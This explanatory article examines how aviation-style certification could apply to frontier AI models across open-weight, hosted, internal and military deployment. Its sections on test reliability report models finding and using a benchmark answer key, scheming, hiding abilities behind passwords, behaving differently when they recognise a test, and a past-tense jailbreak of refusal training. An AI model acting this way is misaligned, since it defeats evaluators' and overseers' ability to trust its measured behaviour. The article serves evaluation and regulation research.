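# Designing a certification basis for AI systems: open-source release, API access, internal use and military use

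## What a certification basis is, in aviation and in proposals for AI

A certification basis is the list of requirements for a particular product. The company must show that the product meets them before a regulator approves it. The term comes from aviation. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show through tests, calculations and inspections that the aircraft meets each requirement, and the regulator has to agree.

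Some researchers and legislators want governments to approve frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, much as they approve aircraft. No country does so yet. *Certified Safe* (Cole Salvador, 2024) adapts the American procedure for aircraft to AI. One difficulty with this adaptation is that what a developer should prove about a model depends heavily on how the model will be released or used. Aviation has this problem only in a mild form. An AI developer can publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model (open-weight release, often loosely called open source). It can keep the model on its own or a cloud provider's servers and let customers use it through an app or a programming interface, or API (hosted access). It can also reserve the model for its own staff (internal use) or supply it to armed forces (military use).

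### Approving a design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, approves a design once. The procedure is in part 21 of the federal aviation rules, available as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. A manufacturer submits drawings, specifications, test reports and computations, and if the FAA finds that the design meets the list of requirements, it issues a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires only that the aircraft match the approved design and be in a condition to fly safely. The manufacturer also needs approval for its production and quality system. The United States issued its first type certificate in 1927. For a large airliner, the process now costs hundreds of millions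 of dollars.

The list for a new design starts from an existing code. The code has separate parts for different categories of aircraft, so a large passenger aeroplane must meet different rules from a large helicopter. According to Salvador, the part for transport aeroplanes alone, the category that includes airliners, contains thousands of detailed conditions. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the applicant must meet the version in force on the date of its application, unless the FAA specifies otherwise or the applicant opts for a later amendment.

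Fixing the date of the applicable rules gives the manufacturer a stable target while it designs and builds. To keep those rules from becoming too outdated, an application normally lasts five years for a transport aircraft and three for any other type. A manufacturer that needs longer can apply again or ask for an extension. With an extension, the date moves forward so that it precedes the certificate by no more than the original time limit.

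eCFR's *Takeoff path*, for example, requires a two-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent, or 12 feet up for every 1,000 feet forward, from 400 feet above the takeoff surface. It must manage this after its critical engine, the one whose loss hurts performance most, has failed during the ground run and stayed off for the rest of the takeoff. Aeroplanes with three engines must manage 1.5 percent and those with four 1.7 percent, again with one engine out. The rule lets the applicant establish the figure by flying the whole takeoff continuously, or by adding up separate segments and checking the result against real takeoffs.

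The other entry concerns the lights that guide passengers out after a crash. The power supply of each emergency lighting unit must last at least ten minutes "at the critical ambient conditions after emergency landing". Neighbouring provisions, in the copy of the rule at LegalFix, cover escape slides with their own independent lighting. The spot where an evacuee first touches the ground must receive at least 0.03 foot-candle with the aircraft tilted at each angle that a collapsed landing-gear leg would produce. Much of the code's value lies in conditions like this, which someone had to anticipate.

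For many common requirements, the FAA also publishes an advisory circular, a guidance document that describes an acceptable way to show that a design complies. Engineers call this method a means of compliance. Manufacturers that use it don't have to devise their own test and convince the regulator that it is adequate.

### When the standard code does not fit

No code anticipates every design, and part 21 has several ways of dealing with the mismatch.

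A special condition is a requirement that the FAA adds for one product because the code lacks adequate or appropriate standards for a "novel or unusual design feature". It must provide a level of safety equivalent to the one the code establishes. Salvador counted 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380 in the FAA's data sheet. They included requirements for the stairways between the aircraft's two decks, its crashworthiness, its protection against strong radio fields, and alpha floor, a system that automatically adds engine thrust when the aircraft gets close to a stall.

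The A380's list had thirty-two additions to a code of thousands of conditions, so most of it existed before Airbus applied. A frontier AI model would have hardly any existing certification code to draw on. Almost every item on its first list would in effect be a special condition, with no established level of safety to match.

A provision in Part 21 comes closer to this predicament. For gliders, airships and other unconventional aircraft that have no code of their own, the FAA applies the portions of existing codes it finds appropriate, or its own criteria that give an equivalent level of safety. Even here, it can borrow from ordinary aeroplanes, because the physics of an airship is fairly familiar to aeronautical engineers and the existing codes provide a level of safety to compare against.

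The FAA can also let a design depart from the code. In a finding of equivalent safety, it accepts that other features of the design make up for a requirement the design doesn't meet as written. An exemption goes further and releases the product from the requirement. Salvador gives the example of Boeing, which in 2014 persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement on crew alerts. During the same certification, Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a federal charge of fraud conspiracy. The exemption and the concealment were different failings. Adding requirements would have done little to prevent the concealment, because a regulator that depends on the applicant for most of its information can check every requirement carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

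The applicant carries the burden of proof. Under the eCFR, it must show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it did so, and sign a statement that it has complied. The FAA may inspect anything it needs to and run its own tests. The applicant may not alter the aircraft between its own checks and the FAA's tests unless the FAA agrees. Reliability flights for an aircraft with a new kind of turbine engine must total at least 300 hours. If the applicant's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, the tests stop until the applicant has corrected the problem.

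Even if a design meets everything on the list, the FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The FAA therefore does not have to approve an unsafe design just because the list's drafters did not foresee the problem.

The resulting type certificate includes the design, the operating limitations and the regulations with which the FAA has recorded compliance. It stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. After approval, the manufacturer must give owners instructions for continued airworthiness, which cover maintenance and inspection. It must also report certain failures, such as an engine failure or a fire from a faulty system, within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred.

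### A scheme for AI, from compute report to deployment card

Salvador modeled his proposal on aviation largely because of its safety record. He wrote in 2024 that American commercial aviation had had two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Neither fact measures the effect of type certification alone, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep aircraft safe. His stronger reason is that developers of large models already plan, train, test and release in distinct stages, as aircraft makers do, so a regulator can put checkpoints between stages.

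He imagines a Federal AI Administration, which he places inside the Department of Energy for concreteness. It would regulate the model itself, and other rules would cover the products that other companies build on it. His process has five phases and includes "gates", where the agency must approve a document or an action before the project can continue.

| Phase | Documents, and who writes them | What the agency decides |
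|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Compute report: the developer | Whether the project enters the process |
| Before training | Application to train: the developer. Training authorization: the agency | Whether training may begin, and on what terms |
| Training | Certification basis: mainly the agency. Certification plan: mainly the developer | Whether the list, the plan and the finished model are ready for formal testing |
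| Compliance showing and finding | Test results and arguments: the developer. Deployment card and instructions for continued safety: the agency | Whether the developer may deploy the model, and in what setting |
| After deployment | Incident reports and further test results: the developer, partly with the agency | Whether the certificate stands |

In the compute report, the developer states how many arithmetic operations it plans to use in training. Only projects above 10^26 operations go on to the next step, with some latitude for unusual designs just below that threshold. Salvador chose training compute because an agency could check it before a model exists. He expected the measure to become less useful as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation.

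Next, the developer in this scheme needs permission to train the model. This step has no close counterpart in aviation, where a manufacturer can build a prototype without a type certificate. Permission is required before training because a trained model can be stolen. It is essentially a computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The application therefore has to describe security at every site that will hold the model, as well as the model's design and data, the training timetable, the safety measures and the planned deployment setting. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts reviews the application.

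The most unusual part of the application is a set of forecasts. The developer must predict a range for the model's performance at various checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. These forecasts determine how much protection the developer has to install before training starts. Salvador argues that this rewards honesty, because a developer that overestimates its model pays for safety measures it did not need, while one that underestimates it risks having the agency halt the run. In an extreme case, where a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast, the board could stop training outright. Whether the incentive works depends on how well anyone can forecast capabilities, and Salvador concedes that some appear without warning.

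While the model trains, the agency and the developer write the documents that will be used to decide approval. The agency leads the work on the certification basis. It would start with general federal requirements that depend on the deployment setting, then add special conditions for whatever is new about the model. For example, if checkpoint tests suggest that the model will be able to navigate the internet by itself, the agency might require it to reliably follow the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. The developer leads the work on the certification plan, which schedules the tests and arguments for each requirement. The plan is good enough if completing it successfully would show that the model meets every requirement.

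Drafting the requirements during training saves months. But while an aircraft maker knows the standing code on the day it applies for certification, this developer would learn some of its requirements after spending much of the training budget, from an agency that had already seen how the model was turning out. This timing lets the agency respond to surprises, but it may also tempt both sides to write requirements that this particular model can pass. A mature general code would reduce that temptation, but a first-generation code would not.

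Formal testing follows the FAA's division of labour. The developer runs experiments and uses the data to argue that the model meets each requirement, and the agency checks both the data and the argument. The agency would have full access to the model's internals. It would repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and build up its own private tests over time.

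Confirming that the product in use is the one that was certified is harder with software than with aircraft. A developer could submit one model and deploy another, or train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who lacks a password. Salvador lists this kind of substitution and secret internal use among the problems that need significant further work before approval regulation can succeed.

If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence or change the model, but after a change it must repeat a large sample of the tests. It can also ask for a different deployment setting, where the requirement does not apply. Salvador expects developers to like that last option because the model stays as it is. The choice of setting has financial consequences, since a model that cannot pass for public release might still pass for a small group of users. The restriction works only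 if the agency can tell when the developer breaks it.

At the end the board considers the evidence as a whole, and the agency writes two documents. The deployment card states the conditions under which the developer may use or offer the model, and any other deployment is illegal. It can also contain shutdown procedures and requirements for monitoring and security. The instructions for continued safety cover periodic tests with the latest techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, reports of incidents and near misses, and notice to the agency before the developer retrains the model to fix a problem. In aviation the manufacturer supplies the equivalent instructions, but Salvador gives the job to the regulator. This suits a field where no one has much experience of maintenance, though it means the agency must specify upkeep for a system that the developer knows better. Certificates would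 not need regular renewal, but inspectors could fine the developer or suspend or revoke its approval.

The process described so far covers how an agency would produce and use a list of requirements, but not what the list should contain. Salvador writes that "unique requirements are needed for each possible deployment environment" and names open-source release, public access through an API, limited deployment, internal deployment and military use. He proposes no explicit set of requirements for any of them, and says in a footnote that a sufficient set would probably be longer than his whole report. That is a fair reason, but the omission matters because an agency cannot certify anything with the five-phase procedure, however well designed, until someone has written the requirements. Salvador himself calls this task perhaps the most threatening of all the challenges to approving AI before it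 reaches the market.

### Certification, licensing, auditing and disclosure

People who discuss AI regulation often use "licensing" and "certification" interchangeably. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported "licensing requirements", he was talking about risk assessments before deployment, which is close to certification. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed the same year was nearer to licensing in the strict sense, because developers would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting as a condition of their licences.

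A licence permits a company to carry out an activity, while certification applies to a product. A developer can be well run and fully licensed and still produce a dangerous model, or be badly run and produce one that passes every test. Aviation regulates both the product and the company, with a type certificate for the design and a production approval for the organisation that builds it. Salvador's scheme focuses more on the product, although his security requirements for data centres resemble the approval of a factory.

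An auditor examines whether a company does what it has promised or what the law requires, and reports a finding. Somebody else decides what to do about it. Auditors can supply evidence for certification, and Salvador would have his agency audit large data centres to catch unauthorised training. But an audit alone cannot keep a product off the market. It also doesn't need a list of requirements fixed for the product in advance, since an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety policy without judging whether the policy was any good.

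Disclosure is a lighter requirement still. The company publishes information, such as test results, and leaves customers, journalists and researchers to interpret it. Registration requires the company to give such information to the government instead of the public. Guha and colleagues, in a survey of these options that Salvador quotes, write that governments often use certification when they think disclosure or registration is too weak a safeguard against harmful activity. Salvador applies that reasoning to frontier AI, and his argument is only as strong as his premise that the possible harms are very large. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could reasonably prefer a disclosure rule, which would burden developers less and still build a record that a regulator might later use to write requirements.

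Liability differs from all of these because it mostly applies after harm has occurred. Courts make negligent companies pay damages, and that threat is supposed to make companies careful. Salvador doubts that this would be enough for frontier AI, because victims would struggle to prove negligence when nobody understands the systems well, and the worst harms could exceed what any company could pay. He would keep liability as a supplement, to give developers another reason to comply with certification.

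As of December 2026, several kinds of rules apply to frontier models, but none is a certification basis. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require a regulator to approve each model before release. Transparency laws in some US states, including California, require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. US federal government staff can review some models before release, but not against a fixed list of requirements that each model must meet.

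## What makes a requirement usable, and whether a list can be complete

*Certified Safe* contains no list of requirements, but Salvador sets out three tests that such a list should pass. Each requirement should be demonstrable and specific, and the list should be comprehensive. Few people would object to any one of these tests, but meeting one can make another harder to meet, and the argument for comprehensiveness has several weak steps.

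### Demonstrable, specific and comprehensive

A requirement is demonstrable if a test exists, or soon will, that can show whether a model meets it. Salvador asks for tests with high sensitivity, by which he means the share of compliant models that pass, and high specificity, the share of non-compliant models that fail. Low sensitivity keeps compliant models off the market, and low specificity lets non-compliant ones onto it. He sets no figure for either, because the right level depends on how much risk the regulator will accept and how reliable experiments on models are.

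A specific requirement is as quantitative and direct as the subject allows. "The model must not be biased" is too vague. Salvador's example of a more specific requirement is a maximum rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose social bias in language models. The developer then knows what to aim for and the agency knows what to check.

If a list of requirements is comprehensive, meeting every item is enough by itself for the agency to be highly confident that the model is ready for its deployment mode.

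The BBQ threshold also shows why these aims conflict. It is easy to test because it measures one narrow part of a broad concern, but a model can pass it and still treat people unfairly in ways the questions don't cover. Salvador warns that highly specific requirements can miss important matters while giving an illusion of safety, and he would let early lists lean towards broad principles.

### How fifty good tests can reject a good model

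Small errors add up over a long list. Suppose a certification basis has 50 independent requirements, and each test passes a compliant model 98 percent of the time. A model that meets every requirement then has about a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of passing all 50 tests, so the agency would wrongly reject it nearly two times in three. For such a model to be certified 95 percent of the time, each test would need to pass compliant models about 99.9 percent of the time.

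The obvious remedy is to let the developer repeat a failed test, but this also gives a faulty model a second chance to pass. Suppose a model violates exactly one requirement, and the relevant test catches the violation 90 percent of the time.

| Rule for each requirement | Chance that a fully compliant model passes all 50 | Chance that a model with one fault passes all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 36% | 3.7% |
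| One retry after a failure | 98% | 19% |
| Best two out of three attempts | 94% | 2.6% |

Allowing a retry saves the good model from rejection but makes approval of the faulty one five times as likely. (The faulty model's approval rate under the one-attempt rule is low partly because the other 49 tests wrongly reject most models.) Requiring two passes out of three approves the good model more often and the faulty one less often than a single attempt does, but it takes more testing. An agency should therefore set its retesting rule in advance and count every attempt. A developer that could quietly rerun the test ten times and submit the best result would get the faulty model past that item about 65 percent of the time.

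All of this assumes that wrong results are due to chance, so repeating the test can correct them. Often repetition won't help, because a good model will keep failing a badly worded question, and a model that can tell it is being tested may pass every time.

### Whether anyone can list every threat

Even perfect tests only cover what is on the list. The leading method for making the list complete is threat modelling, in which people describe each path by which a system could do harm and derive a requirement from it. Salvador gives an aviation example. Both pilots might become incapacitated, so the code requires an emergency means for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. Written out in full, the argument for a complete list goes like this:

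1. People can list, as threat models, every way the model could cause unacceptable harm in its deployment mode.
2. For each threat model, they can write a requirement that prevents the harm or makes it acceptably unlikely.
3. If the model meets each requirement separately, it is safe as a whole.
4. So a model that meets every requirement is ready to deploy.

The opening premise is weak because nobody can list a harm they haven't thought of. Aircraft and drugs have decades of accidents to learn from, while frontier AI has only a few years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives examples of failures that ordinary testing missed. In one study, researchers got round refusal training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Help with dangerous tasks was an obvious threat to list, but this way of getting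 it was much less obvious. In another study, models that researchers had retrained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

People also tend to assume that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. Salvador calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who described it. *Certified Safe* mentions a 2010 incident in which trading algorithms briefly wiped $1 trillion off stock markets. An agency that treated this as the worst case would plan for large, temporary financial losses but write no requirements for a pandemic.

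The word "unacceptable" also leaves unstated a decision about which harms count. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an influential framework for frontier AI counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That excludes, for instance, psychological harm from a model that flatters its users. They ask whether a model that pursues a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches the billions, and who decides. A list can be complete only relative to someone's decision about which harms are unacceptable.

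Feakins and colleagues consider deriving requirements one of the hardest parts of the job in AI, because AI has few established standards to start from, unlike other industries. Some hazards also can't be eliminated. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radioactive spill, and a model that has learned biology from its training data will retain some of that knowledge. For such hazards, a requirement can only limit the risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

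Perhaps the most doubtful premise is that a system is safe as a whole if it passes each test separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in complicated, tightly connected systems, parts that each seem robust can interact and fail in ways their designers never expected. For example, a model might pass one test for resisting instructions hidden in web pages and another for making payments accurately, yet still follow a hidden instruction to pay a bill. A list of 50 threats contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so no agency could test every combination. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that benchmarks may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system does in practice.

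Some interactions occur outside the product. A few models support applications in healthcare, finance and many other fields, so one fault can appear in all of them at once, and Bengio and colleagues add that separately developed models may share weaknesses. Engineers have methods for studying dependencies between components, operators and surroundings. These methods find more of the dangerous combinations but can't show that none remain.

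Regulators already work with incomplete lists. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, which governs American space launches, requires an operator that relies on a flight hazard analysis to identify all "reasonably foreseeable" hazards, including those from interactions between subsystems, software and people. The operator must also have a method for identifying new hazards throughout the life of the vehicle. After each flight, it must compare the data with its earlier assumptions and resolve any inconsistency before that vehicle flies again. This is a sensible standard, and an AI agency could adopt much of it, but a popular model is in constant use and has no equivalent of the pause between flights for this review.

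So an agency should treat the list as a minimum and add a way to catch risks it omits. Salvador recommends public comment, discussion between government agencies and commissioned studies of new risks, in addition to the board's final review. The FAA's power to refuse an unsafe design serves the same purpose. This gives the developer less certainty, because it could meet every requirement and still be refused.

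### The problem of numbers

In some fields a regulator can say exactly how much risk is too much. For each launch, American rules cap the expected number of casualties among the general public at 0.0001 and the chance of harm to any one member at one in a million. The collective limit covers falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. The FAA decides case by case for other hazards. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the operator's method of estimating risk to give results that are consistent with past mishaps and tests, or more cautious.

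AI developers have no comparable record to check their calculations against. Bengio and colleagues write that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI model will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

Testing alone would be a slow way to fill the gap. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model gives a certain harmful answer less than once in a million conversations, a tester needs about three million conversations without that answer. These conversations must also resemble the ones real users will have, which nobody knows before release. And counting is useless when a single event would be catastrophic, such as an attack with an engineered virus, because a regulator can't wait for a few to happen.

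The gap is wider for some threats than for others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of vulnerability databases and breach reports. Experts on biological weapons have little history and must reason about attacks that have not happened. The usual substitute for historical data is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers a series of questionnaires and moves towards an agreed estimate. Analysts can then run simulations to see how uncertainty in each estimate affects the total. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from expert belief and revise it as test results come in, but warns that experts may overweight recent, well-publicised failures. The resulting number is useful for comparing threats and exposing disagreements, but it would be a mistake to enforce it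 as if it came from crash statistics.

Salvador also mentions a proposal to assign a probability to each claim about a model, such as a 99.7 percent chance that it does not make racist decisions, and then combine the probabilities. The uncertainty again compounds. If a certification basis rests on 50 independent claims, each 99.7 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 86 percent.

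An agency may not need precise numbers. British safety law uses the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for the risk keeps reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Salvador would add a ceiling on risk, so that no developer could excuse a clearly intolerable risk by saying that reducing it was impractical.

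ALARP works well for ordinary hazards, where people can roughly compare the cost of a safeguard with the injuries it would prevent. It is less useful for the harms that motivate frontier AI regulation. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem infinite, and no precaution would then be disproportionate. Salvador's ceiling avoids that result, but someone has to decide where the ceiling is, which again requires a number. ALARP also requires only what is practicable, which may not be much in a young field. If the best available safeguard is poor, a developer can install it, satisfy the principle and still have a dangerous model.

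### Safety cases for requirements no single test can settle

Some requirements, such as "The model will not deceive the people who oversee it", are too abstract for any one experiment to test. A developer can instead submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries followed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks.

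Salvador suggests setting out these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of diagram engineers use for aircraft, railways and submarines. The goal at the top is the claim the developer has to establish. A strategy explains how the developer will divide that claim into subgoals, for example by threat model or deployment context. The developer keeps dividing the subgoals until each is small enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. A reviewer who is not convinced can then point to the exact step that fails.

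Feakins and colleagues built an example for a frontier model. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that goal are two dangers: that the model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they argue from controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach evidence to each control.

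They criticize most earlier safety cases for AI, which tend to argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong just before release. They reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the tests it passes are only one part of the case. They also found a published diagram in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rested directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided.

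The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk from the start of a project. Both can be right. A company writing a document to win approval will tend to argue for approval, so much depends on whether reviewers have the skill and authority to challenge it.

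A safety case also depends on a complete list of hazards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes normal practice, in which engineers first list the hazards and then often divide the argument according to that list. If they leave out a hazard, no branch of the argument will address it.

### How far to trust the test results

Every approach so far depends on evidence from tests, and findings from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on how far those tests can be trusted. Part of the problem is measurement error. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format, such as multiple-choice or open-ended questions. A requirement that allows harmful behaviour in at most 10 percent of cases means little unless it specifies the format, which should match how people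 will use the model.

Models that recognise tests are a worse problem, because they bias results in one direction. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions designed to measure web research, guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other published evidence. By examining a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that the model recognised an evaluation in about 26 percent of problems on one coding benchmark and 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. In a separate alignment evaluation, another Claude model said in roughly 9 percent of transcripts that it might be in a test. Counting only the cases where a model says it might be in a test therefore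 probably misses many others.

Recognising a test matters if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is good evidence that it can. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models to scheme (covertly pursue their own aims) less, and the measured rate fell from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. But the training also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test and fell when they introduced such reasoning. So some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

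Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as P_T − P_D, where P_T is the rate of a behaviour in tests and P_D is its rate in real use. Suppose a requirement allows scheming in at most 10 percent of real cases, and the test finds 5 percent. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25 percent, so the model passes the test but violates the requirement. The researchers also prove that a score averaged across the two settings cannot reveal the differential. One model might behave well in every test and never in real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator weights the settings equally, both models score 50 percent.

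If a model carries out a dangerous task in a test, it can carry out that task under those conditions, even if it suspected it was being tested. Such suspicion most weakens claims of the form "the model rarely does this", especially claims about deception and other behaviour that a model can hold back. This is a problem for anyone drafting a certification basis, because most safety requirements have that form.

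*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. An approval agency would need to decide in advance how to treat such an outcome. Under the aviation principle that the applicant has to show compliance, the agency should treat the requirement as not yet met.

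Better-disguised tests may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to tell records of real coding work from records of ordinary tasks in its own test environment, and they did little better than chance. But in one comparison, both models could, when prompted, distinguish real work from tests of whether they would sabotage research. Testers seem to imitate everyday work quite well but to have more difficulty staging the rare, dramatic situations that matter most.

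An agency also cannot measure evaluation awareness once and correct for it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and finds that this awareness consists of at least three weakly related traits. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant.

Any method that examines only a model's answers is also limited. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that behaves differently when its input has a feature that is rare in tests but common in real use. If the feature occurs in one test prompt in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has less than a 10 percent chance of encountering it. Retesting with similar prompts adds little. This is a strong argument for Salvador's proposal to give the agency full access to a model's internals, although methods for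 interpreting them are still unreliable.

### Aviation's own trouble with machine learning

The immaturity of AI regulation explains only part of this, because some of aviation's best-established rules also fail for machine learning. Under DO-178C, the standard that manufacturers normally use for aircraft software, engineers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the results. They must also show that the program contains no surplus code. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains that engineers cannot do this when training sets millions of parameters from examples, because they cannot point to the parameters that implement a particular requirement. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed the standards for aircraft systems, safety, software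 and hardware and concluded that they do not apply directly to machine learning.

Durand and colleagues would judge the model by its performance instead. The applicant first defines the system's operating conditions, such as locations, weather, times of day and types of runway, and how common each will be. A separate team then estimates how often the system fails, using test data that the developers never see. The permitted failure rate depends on the consequences. In their illustration, a camera system may miss a runway once in 10,000 approaches, while a catastrophic error in the aircraft's reported pitch must happen no more than once in a billion. The camera system has a small role and does not operate the controls, and conventional software supervises it.

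Another approach replaces the line-by-line rules with three broad claims, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA under the name Overarching Properties. As Luettig and colleagues set them out, a product should have all three:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, given what people want from it.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description states, under foreseeable operating conditions.
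- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant supports each claim with an argument, which it divides into smaller premises until evidence can settle them, much as in a safety case. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this on a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They assigned the system the strictest safety category. They call the results promising but say the method needs further work. The FAA sponsored the study, but the study does not represent FAA policy.

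A frontier model would be much harder to assess than the runway system. The runway system's one job is to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and engineers can describe that job almost completely. Nobody can write a complete description of what a general-purpose model should do, since people buy it for tasks that its developer never imagined. Innocuity would be even harder to show. A model may have abilities that a customer doesn't need, such as knowledge of pathogens or skill at breaking into computers, and the developer would have to show that none of them has an unacceptable effect. This is again the problem of making a complete list, though a developer that confines its model to a few well-described tasks has a better chance of solving it.

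## Why the deployment setting should change the requirements

A developer that confines its model to a few tasks has fewer harms to worry about. It can also control who gets the model and what they can do with it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can read the logs and close an abuser's account, but one that has published the weights (the trained parameters) can do neither. If the requirements ignored this difference, both companies would have to produce the same evidence, and some of it would be worthless for one of them.

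### Six questions that define a deployment mode

Developers have more options than making a model fully open or keeping it closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open, where everything is public, including the training data. More open access lets outsiders study and audit a model more thoroughly, but gives the developer less control over what people do with it.

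A regulator would need to adapt this scale. Staged release is a schedule. For example, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The difference between downloadable and fully open matters a lot to researchers who want the training data, but less to a safety agency, because anyone can run and alter the model in both cases. The scale also doesn't cover military use, because it describes how much of a system a developer releases, not who commands the people using it. Six questions separate the four deployment modes more directly.

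| Question | Open-weight release | Hosted access | Internal use | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Anyone who downloads them | The developer or its cloud provider | The developer | The armed forces, a contractor or the developer |
| Who can alter the model? | Anyone with the skill and hardware | The developer, and customers if it lets them | The developer's staff | Whoever holds the weights |
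| Who can see how people use it? | Nobody, for private copies | The developer | The developer, if it keeps and reads logs | The armed forces, and sometimes the developer |
| Who can withdraw it? | Nobody | The developer | The developer | Whoever runs the servers |
| Who is exposed to its failures? | Users and the public | Users and the public | Staff and company systems first, then the public | Troops, civilians and opposing forces |
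| Who has authority over the user? | Only the law | The developer, through its terms of service | The employer | The chain of command |

"Anyone" in the open-weight column needs some qualification. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that people may be unable to use a model even after its developer has released it. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on your own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. But people can rent such chips, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's large reasoning model can run on a personal computer. So the number of people who can use an open model tends to grow after release, even if the developer does nothing more.

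The military column is the least settled, because armed forces can get a model in several ways. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, explains why the Pentagon might prefer a model it can run on its own infrastructure and retrain with government data. Developers of closed models are unlikely to hand over their weights for this. Under the six questions, an officer who drafts a memo with an ordinary public chatbot is mostly using hosted access, since being in the military doesn't by itself change the deployment mode.

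A deployment mode is also different from a use case, such as hiring or medicine. A hospital and a recruitment agency can use the same hosted model, and each may need to meet further rules for its own product. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, makes this distinction in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which leaves evaluating particular uses to the companies that build applications.

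The same guidance bases its recommendations on capability as well as release type. A developer picks one of three capability types, from narrow models to frontier ones, and then one of four release types: open access, restricted API and hosted access, closed development, or research release.

### The argument for different requirements

How much harm a model causes depends partly on what people can do with it, which varies by deployment mode. A test supports claims only about the setting it imitates. An agency should therefore vary both its requirements and the evidence it asks for by deployment mode.

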